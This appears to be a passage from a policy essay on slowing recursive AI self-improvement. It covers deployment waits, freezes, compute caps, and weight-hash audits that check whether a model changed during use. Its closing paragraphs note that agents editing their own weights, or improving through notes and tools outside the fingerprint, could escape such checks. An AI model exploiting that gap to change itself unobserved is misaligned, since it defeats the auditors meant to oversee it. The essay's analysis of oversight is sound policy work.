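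Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a more detailed model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a company's models. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. He supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

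Anthropic has said it will try a voluntary 14-day wait. Lifland thinks the practice would be useful, and estimates that keeping it up throughout a takeoff would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. But Häggström (2026) is scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He imagines that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of capability. Six waits would add up to only 84 days, even if each day of waiting delayed progress by a full day.

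A wait also ends, after which the company can use the new model for as much AI research as it likes. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes a wait from a "freeze", which would permanently bar models above a chosen level of capability from AI research. The post also discusses limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to improving AI. It concludes that this limit would slow progress sooner, while a wait or a freeze would have more effect in the long run, so the best policy might be to combine them.

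### The case for rules that inspectors can check

Rules about design have a weakness because people can build self-improving systems in many ways. A law that banned changing a model's weights during use would not affect an agent that rewrites its own tools, and a law that banned both would not affect a company that trains a new model every few months. The online magazine Foom argues that the large technical differences between methods of self-improvement also make safety research harder.

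The best argument for rules about design is that they are easier to enforce than rules about activity or results. An inspector enforcing a rule about activity has to find out what a model's work is for. A request to speed up a data-loading program might come from a team training the next model or from one running a website. A rule about results requires tests that reveal what a model can do, and the inspector has to decide how much capability is too much. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* notes that there is still no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.

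Checking whether a model's weights have changed is much simpler. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a company send an auditor a "hash" of each new version of a model, a short fingerprint calculated from its exact weights. The company could then use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. An auditor could use the same hash to enforce a ban on learning during use, by recalculating it a month later from the weights on the company's computers. If even one weight had changed, the hash would almost certainly be different.

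Such a ban would also rule out some of the fastest forms of self-improvement. A model that edited its own weights might complete a round in minutes, and thousands of agents that shared what they learned could improve every day. Under the ban, these changes would have to wait for a separate training run, and people could test the result before using it.

Amodei's 60-day wait depends on something like this, because it makes sense only if the model is the same on day 60 as on day 1. If the weights changed every hour, the company would have to either restart the wait every hour or let an untested model work on its successor. Even with fixed weights, an agent can improve through its notes and tools, which don't affect the fingerprint, so the auditor would also need a record of the harness.
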